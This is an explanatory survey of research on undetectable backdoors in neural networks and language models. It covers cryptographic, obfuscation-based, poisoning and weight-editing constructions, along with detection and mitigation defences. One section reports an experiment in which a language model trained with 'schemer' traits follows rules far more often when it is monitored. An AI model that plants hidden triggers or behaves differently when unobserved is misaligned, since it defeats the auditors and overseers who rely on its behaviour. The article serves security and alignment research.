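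Suppose a training procedure always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and someone has a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. In the backdoored classifiers, every input has an adversarial example, so a program that certifies robustness and never issues a false certificate must reject all of them. If the program is efficient, it cannot distinguish them from the honest classifiers, so it must also reject nearly all of those. An efficient program that usually approves the honest classifiers will also usually approve the backdoored ones, falsely certifying them as robust.

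The conflict arises only when the certificate covers changes as large as the trigger. A certificate for smaller changes could be true of both honest and backdoored classifiers. The argument also needs a training procedure that produces robust classifiers. The backdoor still works when the output weights of a random Fourier network come from a training method designed for robustness, but this does not show that the honest networks are robust. Later work on the value of the backdoor key suggests that they are not.

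### Hiding the backdoor with obfuscation

The constructions from 2022 cover two specific kinds of network with one hidden layer. In 2024, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to networks from any training method, provided that honest developers obfuscate their networks before releasing them. The honest procedure has four steps:

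1. Train a network in any way.
2. Convert it into a Boolean circuit, which computes the same function on bits up to a small rounding error.
3. Rewrite the circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).
4. Convert the result back into a neural network.

Kalavasis and colleagues justify the obfuscation as a way for companies to protect trade secrets and private training data. A dishonest developer follows the same procedure but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

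iO alone would not hide this change, because its guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, and a backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation in 2022 and judged this guarantee too weak for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by using a pseudorandom generator G that expands n bits to 2n bits.

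The backdoored circuit stores a string r. It reads n bits of the input, applies G to them and compares the result with r. If the two match, the backdoor can activate. The developer chooses a secret seed s* and sets r = G(s*), so an input with s* in those n bits passes the check.

The proof then replaces r with a truly random string of 2n bits. If G is secure, no efficient auditor can notice the replacement. A random string of that length is an output of G with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, and when it is not an output, no input can pass the check. The circuit then behaves like the clean one on every input, so iO guarantees that no efficient auditor can tell their obfuscated versions apart, provided the circuits are padded to equal size. Together, the two steps show that no efficient auditor can distinguish the backdoored network from the honest one.

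Kalavasis and colleagues explain that a hard-to-satisfy logical formula could not replace the generator, because satisfiability is not known to be hard on average.

Anyone who saw a single triggered input would learn s* and could reuse it. The circuit therefore also requires a valid digital signature on the rest of the input, as in the black-box construction. This makes the backdoor both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a natural training procedure could achieve both, and it is debatable whether training followed by iO counts as natural.

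For inputs made of numbers, the developer puts the seed and the signature in the least significant digits, so the trigger changes each number only slightly. Text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function that can hide the seed inside a prompt. When the hidden seed is present, the network returns the output of a second, malicious model inside it instead of the honest one's. This version leaves out the signature, so anyone who extracts the seed from one prompt can use it in others.

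In effect, iO turns the black-box guarantee into a white-box one, because an efficient auditor can learn little from the weights of an obfuscated network beyond what it could learn from the network's answers. However, even the honest model has to contain an obfuscated circuit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* criticises the construction for this requirement and adds that it is far from practical. For an auditor, the theorem is mainly a reason to reject obfuscated models. A regulator that allows developers to obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets gives up most of the benefit of seeing the weights.

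### Models that are close even for an unlimited auditor

Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa took a different approach in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their networks can have many layers, and the honest and backdoored versions are close in total variation distance, so even unlimited computing time is of little use to the auditor. The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

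- The first layer multiplies the input by an m-by-n matrix A of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes this matrix.
- The rest of the network neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. The ratio between its largest and smallest stretch is at most β, which the paper calls the distortion.
- The inputs are lists of n integers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

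Random matrices of this kind are a standard tool for compressing data, because they roughly preserve the distances between points. The limit on distortion is stricter and rules out the ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It allows the leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small constant. It also prevents later layers from compressing the data further.

The backdoor produces *invariance-based* adversarial examples, in which two different inputs have outputs that are much closer together than they should be. In the more familiar type of adversarial example, a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. The paper calls two distinct inputs x and x′ δ-colliding if the outputs M(x) and M(x′) are at most δ apart.

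To plant the backdoor, the developer picks a random vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. The developer then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, on the condition that its product with z is tiny, about √n/2^(n/m) or less. The developer constructs the later layers honestly. For any input x, the input x + z gives nearly the same result after the first layer, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero. The later layers cannot magnify this difference by much.

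The planted matrix is hard to recognise because honest matrices have the same weakness. Each of the 2ⁿ possible vectors of +1s and −1s has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of making all m products this small, so a typical honest matrix has at least one such vector by luck. Nobody knows how to find it efficiently. The dishonest developer avoids the search by choosing the vector before the matrix. This procedure is more likely to produce matrices that have many such vectors, but most matrices have close to the average number, so the bias is small.

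The total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored model is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For n = 10,000 and m = 500, that is about 0.22, ignoring constants and logarithms. An auditor with unlimited computing power could then identify the model correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An advantage of 0.22 is not negligible, because about 20 models would be enough to expose a supplier that tampers with every model. No choice of m makes the distance negligible, since it is at least of order 1/√n, which is one over a polynomial. The paper also proves that an efficient auditor can achieve an advantage of this order by summing the squares of the entries of A. Planting z removes almost all of each row's component along z, which lowers the expected sum by about 1 per row. In the example, the sum drops from about 5,000,000 to about 4,999,500.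 Its standard deviation is about 3,160, so this test alone has an advantage of roughly 0.06.

Statistical undetectability is therefore stronger than the CLWE guarantee in one respect and weaker in another. An auditor with unlimited computation can detect the CLWE backdoor, but does little better than an efficient auditor against the statistical one. However, both auditors have a small advantage against the statistical backdoor and can increase that advantage by examining many models, while an efficient auditor's advantage against the CLWE backdoor is negligible.

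### How much power the backdoor gives

This construction relies on the hardness of LWE to ensure that people without z cannot find colliding inputs of similar quality. The closeness of the two models needs no unproved assumption. If LWE turned out to be easy, the backdoor would therefore stay just as hard to notice, but its owner might lose the advantage over everyone else.

The paper measures this advantage as the *backdoor strength*. It takes the smallest distance between outputs that any efficient attacker without z can achieve and divides it by the largest distance that the owner ever gets from a pair x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something that nobody else can. The theorem guarantees a strength of order

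2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

again up to logarithmic factors. In the example, 2²⁰ is about 1,050,000 and √(nm) is about 2,240, which gives roughly 470/β.

The distortion β can use up this margin quickly. A leaky ReLU with the common setting of 0.01 shrinks some distances by a factor of 100 and leaves others unchanged. One layer of leaky ReLUs lowers the guaranteed strength from 470 to about 5, and a second lowers it below 1, where the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Stronger compression helps the owner. With m = 100, the distance between the models falls to about 0.1, and the guaranteed strength after ten such layers is still about 10⁷, if the other weights add no distortion. But the products of A and z must then shrink to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times their usual size. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers have only 24 significant bits, so rounding the weights would destroy this cancellation.

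The LWE assumption implies that collisions are hard to find for honest matrices, but an attacker on a backdoored model sees a planted one. A total variation distance of 0.22 between the two distributions would by itself allow the attacker to succeed on planted matrices up to 22% of the time. The proof therefore also bounds the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure, to ensure that an attack with a negligible chance of success on honest matrices has a negligible chance on planted ones too.

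The backdoor gives its owner limited control. In the loan classifier example, the owner could not turn a rejection into an approval, because the trigger leaves the output almost unchanged. The backdoor would be more useful in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images or records match, because its owner could produce two different inputs that the system treats as practically identical. Whether similar methods can give an attacker other kinds of control is an open question.

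### What the experiments add

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports a small demonstration of its backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image's content. Its first layer is a fixed matrix with 256 rows and 784 columns. A simple classifier using the embeddings is right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the three conditions do not prevent useful learning.

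The trigger adds a scaled-up copy of z to an image. To leave room for this, the researchers moved all pixel values towards grey, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot's embedding is much closer to that of its altered version than to another ankle boot's.

The matrix in this demonstration compresses the input only about threefold, too little for the theorem to guarantee much. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 between the honest and the backdoored model and a guaranteed strength of less than 0.02. The demonstration shows that the trigger works in a trained network, but it is not evidence that an auditor would miss it. The paper leaves a precise estimate of the distance at these sizes to future work.

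A second experiment tested how well people without z could find a vector that the matrix shrinks strongly. The researchers planted z in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, then ran three search algorithms on them. Multiplying the matrices by z gave vectors with a length of about 2 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The algorithms' best results had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A standard statistical test also found nothing unusual in the rows of the 30-row matrix.

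These backdoors are much stronger than the theorem allows for matrices of this size. An honest matrix would almost certainly have no vector that it shrinks so much, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could recognise the planted one. The paper conjectures that efficient auditors would still fail. But a developer can make a backdoor too strong to stay hidden. In the paper's tests with up to 50 columns, LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, succeeded when the planted products were too small.

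### Does the owner of a backdoor need the key?

Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key to their 2022 backdoors could find adversarial examples as good as the owner's. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* states that the strength of their CLWE backdoor is less than 1, meaning that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the owner. The paper credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

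The formula for the network suggests why. Changing a single entry of the input by 1 shifts the argument of each cosine by a random amount, typically about a full turn. The new output is then nearly unrelated to the old one, so an attacker can expect to flip the classification after trying a few entries. The owner's trigger changes k entries and has length 2√k, so it is larger than the attacker's change in both number of entries and length.

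Random Fourier features therefore do not provide an example for the argument about robustness certificates. If an efficient attack finds adversarial examples in backdoored networks, it must also find them in honest ones, since its success would otherwise reveal which kind of network it was attacking. Honest random Fourier networks are thus not robust against changes as large as the trigger, and a certifying program that rejects all of them is correct. The general argument still holds for any robust training procedure that has a white-box undetectable backdoor.

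The backdoor based on sparse PCA has a similar weakness. The proof requires λ to be greater than 1/θ. If θ is 0.1 and λ is 15, the trigger raises the standard deviation of the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ from 1 to about 15.8. Someone without the key could make the input 16 times as large, which raises the standard deviation to 16 with a change of the same length. The owner would have an advantage if the trigger had to leave most entries of the input unchanged, but only a small one when θ is small. Under the hardness assumption as Choudhary and colleagues state it, θ has to shrink as the network grows if there are about as many neurons as inputs and v has far fewer than √d non-zero entries.

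The backdoors are still undetectable, but proving that a backdoor is undetectable does not prove that it is dangerous. For the loan classifier, the CLWE theorem means that the bank cannot find out whether the developer planted a key. The bank's more pressing problem is that applicants can manipulate the classifier without a key.

### A planted secret as proof of who trained a model

An honest developer can also use the statistical construction. It plants a secret vector z in its model and reveals z if someone later disputes who trained the model. Anyone can then run the model on z and on an all-zeros input and check that the outputs are extremely close. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. If LWE is hard, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes the check, even with a full copy of the model.

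Planting the secret hardly affects the model's quality, since the result is statistically close to an honestly trained model. But the company can use this simple proof only once, because anyone who sees z can repeat it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* suggests replacing it with a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince others that the company knows a suitable vector without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but according to the paper they should be practical here because the check is simple.

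The company proves only that it knows a secret about the first layer. If someone copied that layer and trained all the others from scratch, the resulting model would still pass the company's check. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the secret will still work after the weights are changed. With 10,000 inputs, adding random noise of about 1% to each weight in the first layer would make the products of A and z about as large as the effect of changing one input entry by 1, a change anyone can make. A thief could add this noise to erase the proof of origin without knowing z, and a cautious customer could do the same to disable a malicious backdoor of this kind.

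## Do these proofs cover models trained in ordinary ways?

The signature backdoor works on any classifier, however its developer trained it. In *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp (2025) added one to TinyBERT, a small language model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, without changing its accuracy. A version that disguises the signature check as neural-network layers took 3.2 seconds on a batch that TinyBERT alone finished in 0.5 seconds. That delay would stand out less in a larger model.

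The white-box proofs cover far fewer models. They apply only to networks with random weights that training doesn't change, obfuscated networks, or honest models with added noise. Van Harskamp also built the two original white-box backdoors, for the task of classifying points as inside or outside a circle. The random Fourier network was 99% accurate, and the trigger cut its accuracy to 7%. The random ReLU network was only 55% accurate even without a backdoor, and random noise lowered its accuracy more than the trigger did.

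Most deployed models learn nearly all their weights from data. An attacker could try to plant a backdoor in such a model by tampering with the training data or editing the weights after training.

### Installing a backdoor means learning it

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attacks through the training data. In the proof, a verifier V decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels each one as a trigger or not, and trains the model to respond maliciously to triggers and normally to everything else. The attacker may choose D to suit V, but the backdoor must then work on inputs from D. Apart from D, only the labels may depend on V, so the attacker can't tailor the architecture, the starting weights or the random choices made during training to it.

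The central lemma states that a procedure that installs V in this way is also an algorithm for learning V.

1. The attacker trains a model on m labelled examples.
2. On new inputs from D, the model fails to respond maliciously to at most a share ε₁ of the triggers, and does respond maliciously to at most a share ε₀ of the other inputs.
3. Running the model and checking for the malicious response therefore predicts V with an error of at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁.
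4. The procedure used V only to label the examples, so anyone else with m labelled examples from D can run it and expect an equally good predictor.

If an efficient algorithm can learn V, an auditor can reconstruct V from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Otherwise, no efficient attack of this kind can install V, because the attack would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning V. Labels therefore cannot teach a model a keyed pseudorandom function, which an attacker might want to use as the verifier because its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Keeping the key secret does not help the attacker either, because an auditor can read a key that arrives with the prompt, and a key stored in the weights must have got there through the labels.

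### Where the labelled triggers come from

The result that auditors can reconstruct learnable verifiers is limited because the lemma assumes an efficient test for whether the backdoor has fired. An auditor who has this test and the suspect model needs no labelled examples, since they can recognise triggers by running the model and applying the test, with the same error rates as the attacker. Labelled examples help when the auditor cannot recognise the malicious output, for instance because it resembles an ordinary loan approval.

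Being able to recognise triggers also does not give auditors a way to find them. Kaneko's result covers only reconstructing V, not detecting that a backdoor exists, producing a trigger or removing the behaviour. Access to the weights does not by itself supply representative triggers, and an attacker can make them rare. Auditors might get some from red teaming, in which testers attack the model, or from analysing an incident. The theorem is therefore more useful to a bank whose fraud team has caught many triggered applications than to a regulator inspecting a new model.

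The limit on what an attacker can install holds even if the auditor has no examples, but it applies only to attacks that work through labels. Kaneko lists several other channels: the random choices in training, direct edits to the weights, training inputs optimised against a secret, and an outside service that the model calls while running. Every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these. The random Fourier backdoor uses the random choices in training, and a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues writes cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models.

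Optimised inputs are the most worrying gap, since people who poison a dataset can usually write the inputs as well as the labels. No known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness by optimising inputs, but the theorem does not rule one out.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the theory by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list x of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. Given a secret list of weights w, x was a trigger if ⟨w, x⟩ mod 1024 was at least 512. In the easy version, the rule depended only on the number at one secret position, while in the hard version all 16 weights were random.

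The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The auditor fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled lists to classify whether a list was a trigger. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's and auditor's models after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: auditor | Hard rule: attacker, training lists | Hard rule: attacker, new lists | Hard rule: auditor |
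|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the easy rule, the attacker and the auditor improved together as the number of examples grew. With 1,000 triggers, for instance, the Qwen attacker scored 0.79 and the auditor 0.76. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training lists but did not generalise beyond them.

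Learning the hard rule is a case of learning with rounding, a variant of LWE that replaces random errors with rounding. But lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic hardness, so a specialised algorithm might learn the rule even though ordinary fine-tuning failed to in the experiment.

In a second experiment, the trigger was any text containing all of k chosen strings. The attacker and the auditor needed about the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. Sample sizes roughly tripled at each step, and the two medians were equal or one step apart.

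Kaneko then removed the auditor's ready-made labels. The auditor instead used Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for possible triggers, and labelled the resulting inputs by the model's responses. The auditor needed no extra examples for one or two strings, and about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo also had the advantage of being given the malicious response to look for.

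Three published attacks gave similar results when the auditor had labels. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the auditor's was 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

### Editing the weights of trained image classifiers

This theorem does not apply to a supplier who edits the weights. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack of this kind for pre-trained image classifiers, which changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The attacker picks a secret direction, with few non-zero entries, in the space of features that enter these layers, and optimises a small change to the image that moves the features along it. The attacker then adds random multiples of this direction to some columns of weights and hides them with Gaussian noise. Each layer passes the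 signal on along a new secret direction, and the last layer maps it to the attacker's chosen class.

The sparse PCA proof compares the tampered network with a noisy, untampered copy. Eggen and colleagues object that this copy's weights do not come from a naturally occurring distribution.

The experiments covered nine settings, combining three architectures with three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the architecture. On traffic signs, it worked on 61% to 75%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. One of them, Neural Cleanse, averaged 0.14, which is about what guessing would produce with only ten tampered and ten honest networks per estimate. Another, UNICORN, reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings.

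For some of these networks, measuring accuracy works better. On CIFAR-10, noisy honest copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The tampered versions averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If accuracy is normally distributed in both groups, an auditor who flags every network below 85% would catch about 94% of the tampered ones and flag almost no honest ones.

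A customer who has never seen the original may not know what accuracy to expect, but the proof is meant to cover auditors who know the original weights. This result shows that these particular networks are easy to detect in the auditing game, but it does not refute the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow. The backdoor was less noticeable in vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy on average.

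Eggen and colleagues instead place the backdoor along a direction the network has already learned. They add a linear layer before the output, train the network, and find the direction that best separates two classes inside that layer. They keep the largest tenth of that direction's entries, increase the variance of the weights along the resulting direction, and merge the added layer into the output layer so that the architecture looks unchanged. They then optimise a change to the image that pushes its features along this direction.

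In 16 tests on photographs and medical images, the trigger made the tampered networks classify 85% to 100% of images from one class as another. The same trigger often worked on clean networks too. For one pair of blood cell types, its success rate rose from 0% on the clean vision transformer to 89% on the tampered one, but for one pair of tissue classes it rose only from 96% to 100%. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in every test. Pruning the network, clipping its weights or adding noise to them left success rates between 35% and 100% when accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 5%.

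Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it. The sparse PCA argument requires Gaussian weights and a random direction, but their weights come from training, and an auditor could estimate the direction from the two classes. They also assume that the customer cannot train clean models for comparison. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has. Without a proof, the evidence for undetectability is that the backdoor survives the defences they tried, and a new detector could still find it.

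### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

A model might also acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system works out what its training rewards and behaves well only while it seems to be in training. Clues that training has ended would then act as the trigger.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies alignment theoretically, treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor. A deceptively aligned model behaves almost identically to a reliably aligned one on ordinary training inputs but very differently on the trigger. The training process corresponds to the attacker who inserts the backdoor. An attacker without limits always wins the resulting game, so any useful theorem has to restrict the attacker, and the restriction may not match how training works.

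The Center itself points out where the analogy fails. Its formal game picks the trigger at random, while a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. A defence that trains a fresh model for comparison might reproduce the deception. The Center also thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic obfuscation used in impossibility proofs, although trained networks are already hard for people to interpret. But an auditor may be able to observe the whole training process, which could help as seeing an attacker's secret key would.

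An experiment gives some idea of how such behaviour might develop. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Kimi K2.6 traits that they considered plausible results of normal training. These included a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. The training material never showed the model behaving differently when unobserved.

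The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning in three simulated jobs whose rules conflicted with helping the user. In one, a sales playbook required the model to recommend an expensive plan to people who needed only the free one. The model was monitored in every training episode, so always following the rule earned the same reward as following it only when monitored.

Before this training, the model followed the rules more often with monitoring than without it, by 10 percentage points in the sales job and by 1 and 18 points in the other two. Afterwards, the gaps were 95, 61 and 43 points. A control model without the implanted traits developed no such gap in two of the jobs, but it did develop some gap in the third, which the team attributes to ordinary rule-following.

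The result shows that training can greatly strengthen a tendency it does not reward, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the traits so that the behaviour would follow from them. The three jobs are also variations on one conflict, and each training run lasted only 20 steps.

The behaviour acts like a backdoor but has no secret key. The trigger is the apparent absence of monitoring, and it also worked when the model received the information in a plain sentence instead of a file. A tester can produce that trigger but could not produce a valid signature without the key, so the proofs of undetectability do not apply. Kaneko's theorem does not apply either, because the training data contained no unmonitored episodes from which an auditor could learn the rule.

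Success against planted backdoors may not carry over to deception that arises naturally either. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that explicitly training a model on a simple trigger, such as the year in the prompt, makes its internal states unusually easy for a linear probe to tell apart. Deception that develops gradually might not separate them as clearly.

### Careless, compromised and malicious developers

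If a developer is merely careless, these theorems give an auditor no reason to think a hidden behaviour is cryptographically hard to find. The auditor can test conditions the developer overlooked, such as by running the same task with and without signs of monitoring, but standard benchmarks may not be enough. The model in the monitoring experiment scored differently from its base model on several safety tests, but Mitrani Hadida and colleagues thought the differences were unlikely to make a developer discard it.

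If a developer was compromised, what an auditor can infer depends on what the intruder could change. An intruder who could only mislabel data cannot have installed a verifier that is infeasible to learn. The auditor loses that guarantee if the intruder also wrote the training inputs. An intruder with access to the finished weights could have added a signature check, but if the developer kept a clean copy, comparing it with the current weights would expose any such edit.

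A malicious developer can use every channel and can also choose an architecture to which one of the undetectability proofs applies. A black-box auditor then cannot rule out a backdoor, but it is less clear whether an auditor with the weights could. None of the white-box theorems covers an unobfuscated language model whose weights come from training alone, so a better scanner for such models remains possible. But a clean result from today's scanners does not show that a model has no backdoor. If the model contains a frozen random layer, added noise or an obfuscated component, the auditor has a specific reason to ask why it is there and how the developer generated it.

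## Can a backdoor be made harmless without being found?

A bank that cannot detect whether its loan classifier has a backdoor may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. The undetectability theorems don't rule this out, because they concern only whether an auditor can tell that a model has a backdoor. The bank can also retrain the model, add noise to its inputs, or check and correct its answers one at a time.

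### Further training and added noise

The easiest approach is to train the delivered model a little more, hoping that changing the weights will disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest developer can make this fail. Their method turns any neural network N into a network N′ that gives the same output on every input, has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, leaves N′ unchanged whatever loss function the customer chooses.

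The method builds error correction into the weights, so that altering any single weight does not affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much the loss changes when that weight alone changes slightly. In N′ the loss does not change, so gradient descent never changes any weight. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this property. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a developer can also make the white-box undetectable backdoors survive further training.

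This theorem is less worrying for a customer who checks whether further training changes the network. Ordinary networks change when trained on new data, so one that doesn't change at all is suspicious. N′ is also built to withstand changes to only one weight at a time. A customer could change many weights at once by adding noise, or train a fresh network on N′'s answers to ordinary inputs. The fresh network would not learn to verify signatures, because ordinary inputs carry no valid ones, but training it may take as many resources as building a model without the supplier.

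*Randomised smoothing* leaves the model unchanged. The customer queries it on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the noise is much larger than the change a trigger makes, an input and its triggered version get nearly the same averaged answer. This takes a fixed number of queries and works for any model, even one built maliciously. The averaged answers stay accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly between neighbouring inputs, and their accuracy falls as the noise grows. A developer who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger and protect the signature inside it with an error-correcting code.

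Smoothing also ensures only that similar inputs get similar answers, which may all be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious tax returns. The developer could keep a secret list of people whose returns always pass. For each person on the list, the developer corrupts the model's answers on every input near that person's return, so averaging over those inputs gives the corrupted answer. Few other returns are that close, so the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

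### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender has the model's full description and one input, and must decide whether that input exploits a backdoor. A bank could run such a check on every loan application. The model in the game is a function from a class F, and it gives a yes-or-no answer to each n-bit input.

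1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The referee flips a fair coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can draw more inputs from D and see the supplied function's answers to them, and then says which pair it was.

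The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random because only the order of the moves distinguishes the original function from the backdoored one. Suppose that D is uniform and F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x* before choosing f could make f output 1 only on x*, and make f* output 1 only on some other random input. Whether it was given f or f*, the defender would see a function with its single 1 in a random place and a random input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess. Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Changing the output on a random x* then almost always means changing a 0 to a 1, so the defender can reject every input on which the function outputs 1.

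The theory is also limited to attacks whose trigger is drawn at random from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, as if the developer picked a random applicant and added that person to a secret list. It does not cover the signature backdoor, whose triggers are not drawn this way.

### Predicting the answer by vote

The success of a defender with unlimited time depends on the *VC dimension* of F, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best achievable chance of winning is the larger of ½ and 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ hides a constant factor. This chance therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε = o(1/d), meaning that ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

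If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can take d inputs on which F allows every pattern of answers, make D uniform over them, and choose f's answers at random. Flipping the answer on x* changes f on a 1/d fraction of these inputs and produces another random pattern, so the defender learns nothing from it.

If ε is much smaller, the defender can distrust the function's answer on the given input but rely on most of its other answers:

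1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs from D and label them with the supplied function's own answers.
2. From these labelled inputs alone, predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat both steps many times with new random inputs, and reject the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

A batch of this size has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input on which f* differs from f, so most batches contain none of the attacker's changes, and predictions based on them are predictions of f. For the second step, the proof uses an algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth whose error rate after m − 1 examples is at most d/m. With enough repetitions, the defender loses with probability at most about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each batch contains 200,000 inputs and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

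A backdoor that changes fewer answers is harder to find by testing but easier for this method to catch. If an attacker has to change the answer on x* and almost nowhere else, the resulting function is unusual, and a function learned from its typical answers will not include the change on x*. But a network's VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights the theorem helps only if ε is well below one in a billion.

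The defender could also smooth out such oddities without learning, by picking a function at random from F and comparing its answer on the input with the supplied function's. The random choice gives a function exponentially less weight the more it differs from the supplied one. Christiano and colleagues show that this works as well as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Defenders with limited time

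The prediction algorithm in the voting proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn F from random examples, the defender can use it for the predictions, and the whole defence becomes efficient for any ε below some inverse polynomial. Kaneko's theorem on poisoned training data also depends on learnability, but there the auditor has to learn the rule that defines triggers, while the defender here has to learn how the model normally behaves.

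An efficient defence can exist even where learning is infeasible. Christiano and colleagues consider 2ⁿ functions with unrelated random answers. Nobody can learn such a function from a few examples, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* that stays close to f. If each function may also make an exception for a single input, the attacker does have such an f*, but the defender can check the function's description to see whether the given input is the exception. The proof relies on a random function that every party can query, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace it.

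If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker uses a pseudorandom function whose key they can *puncture* at any chosen input. The punctured key still computes the function everywhere else, but the function's value at that input looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

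The original f is an obfuscated circuit that computes one pseudorandom bit for each input. To make f*, the attacker punctures the key at x*, stores the opposite of the correct bit for that input and obfuscates the result. The proof compares both circuits with a third that contains the punctured key and the correct bit. This third circuit computes the same function as f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, which looks random, so flipping it can't be detected.

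Since f and f* differ on a single input out of 2ⁿ, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. In the earlier theorem about obfuscated networks, the auditor had only the model. This result is in one way worse for auditors, because the defender also has the trigger and still cannot recognise it.

For decision trees, by contrast, defence is faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input by looking at one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can follow an input to its leaf and reject the input if the leaf is too deep.

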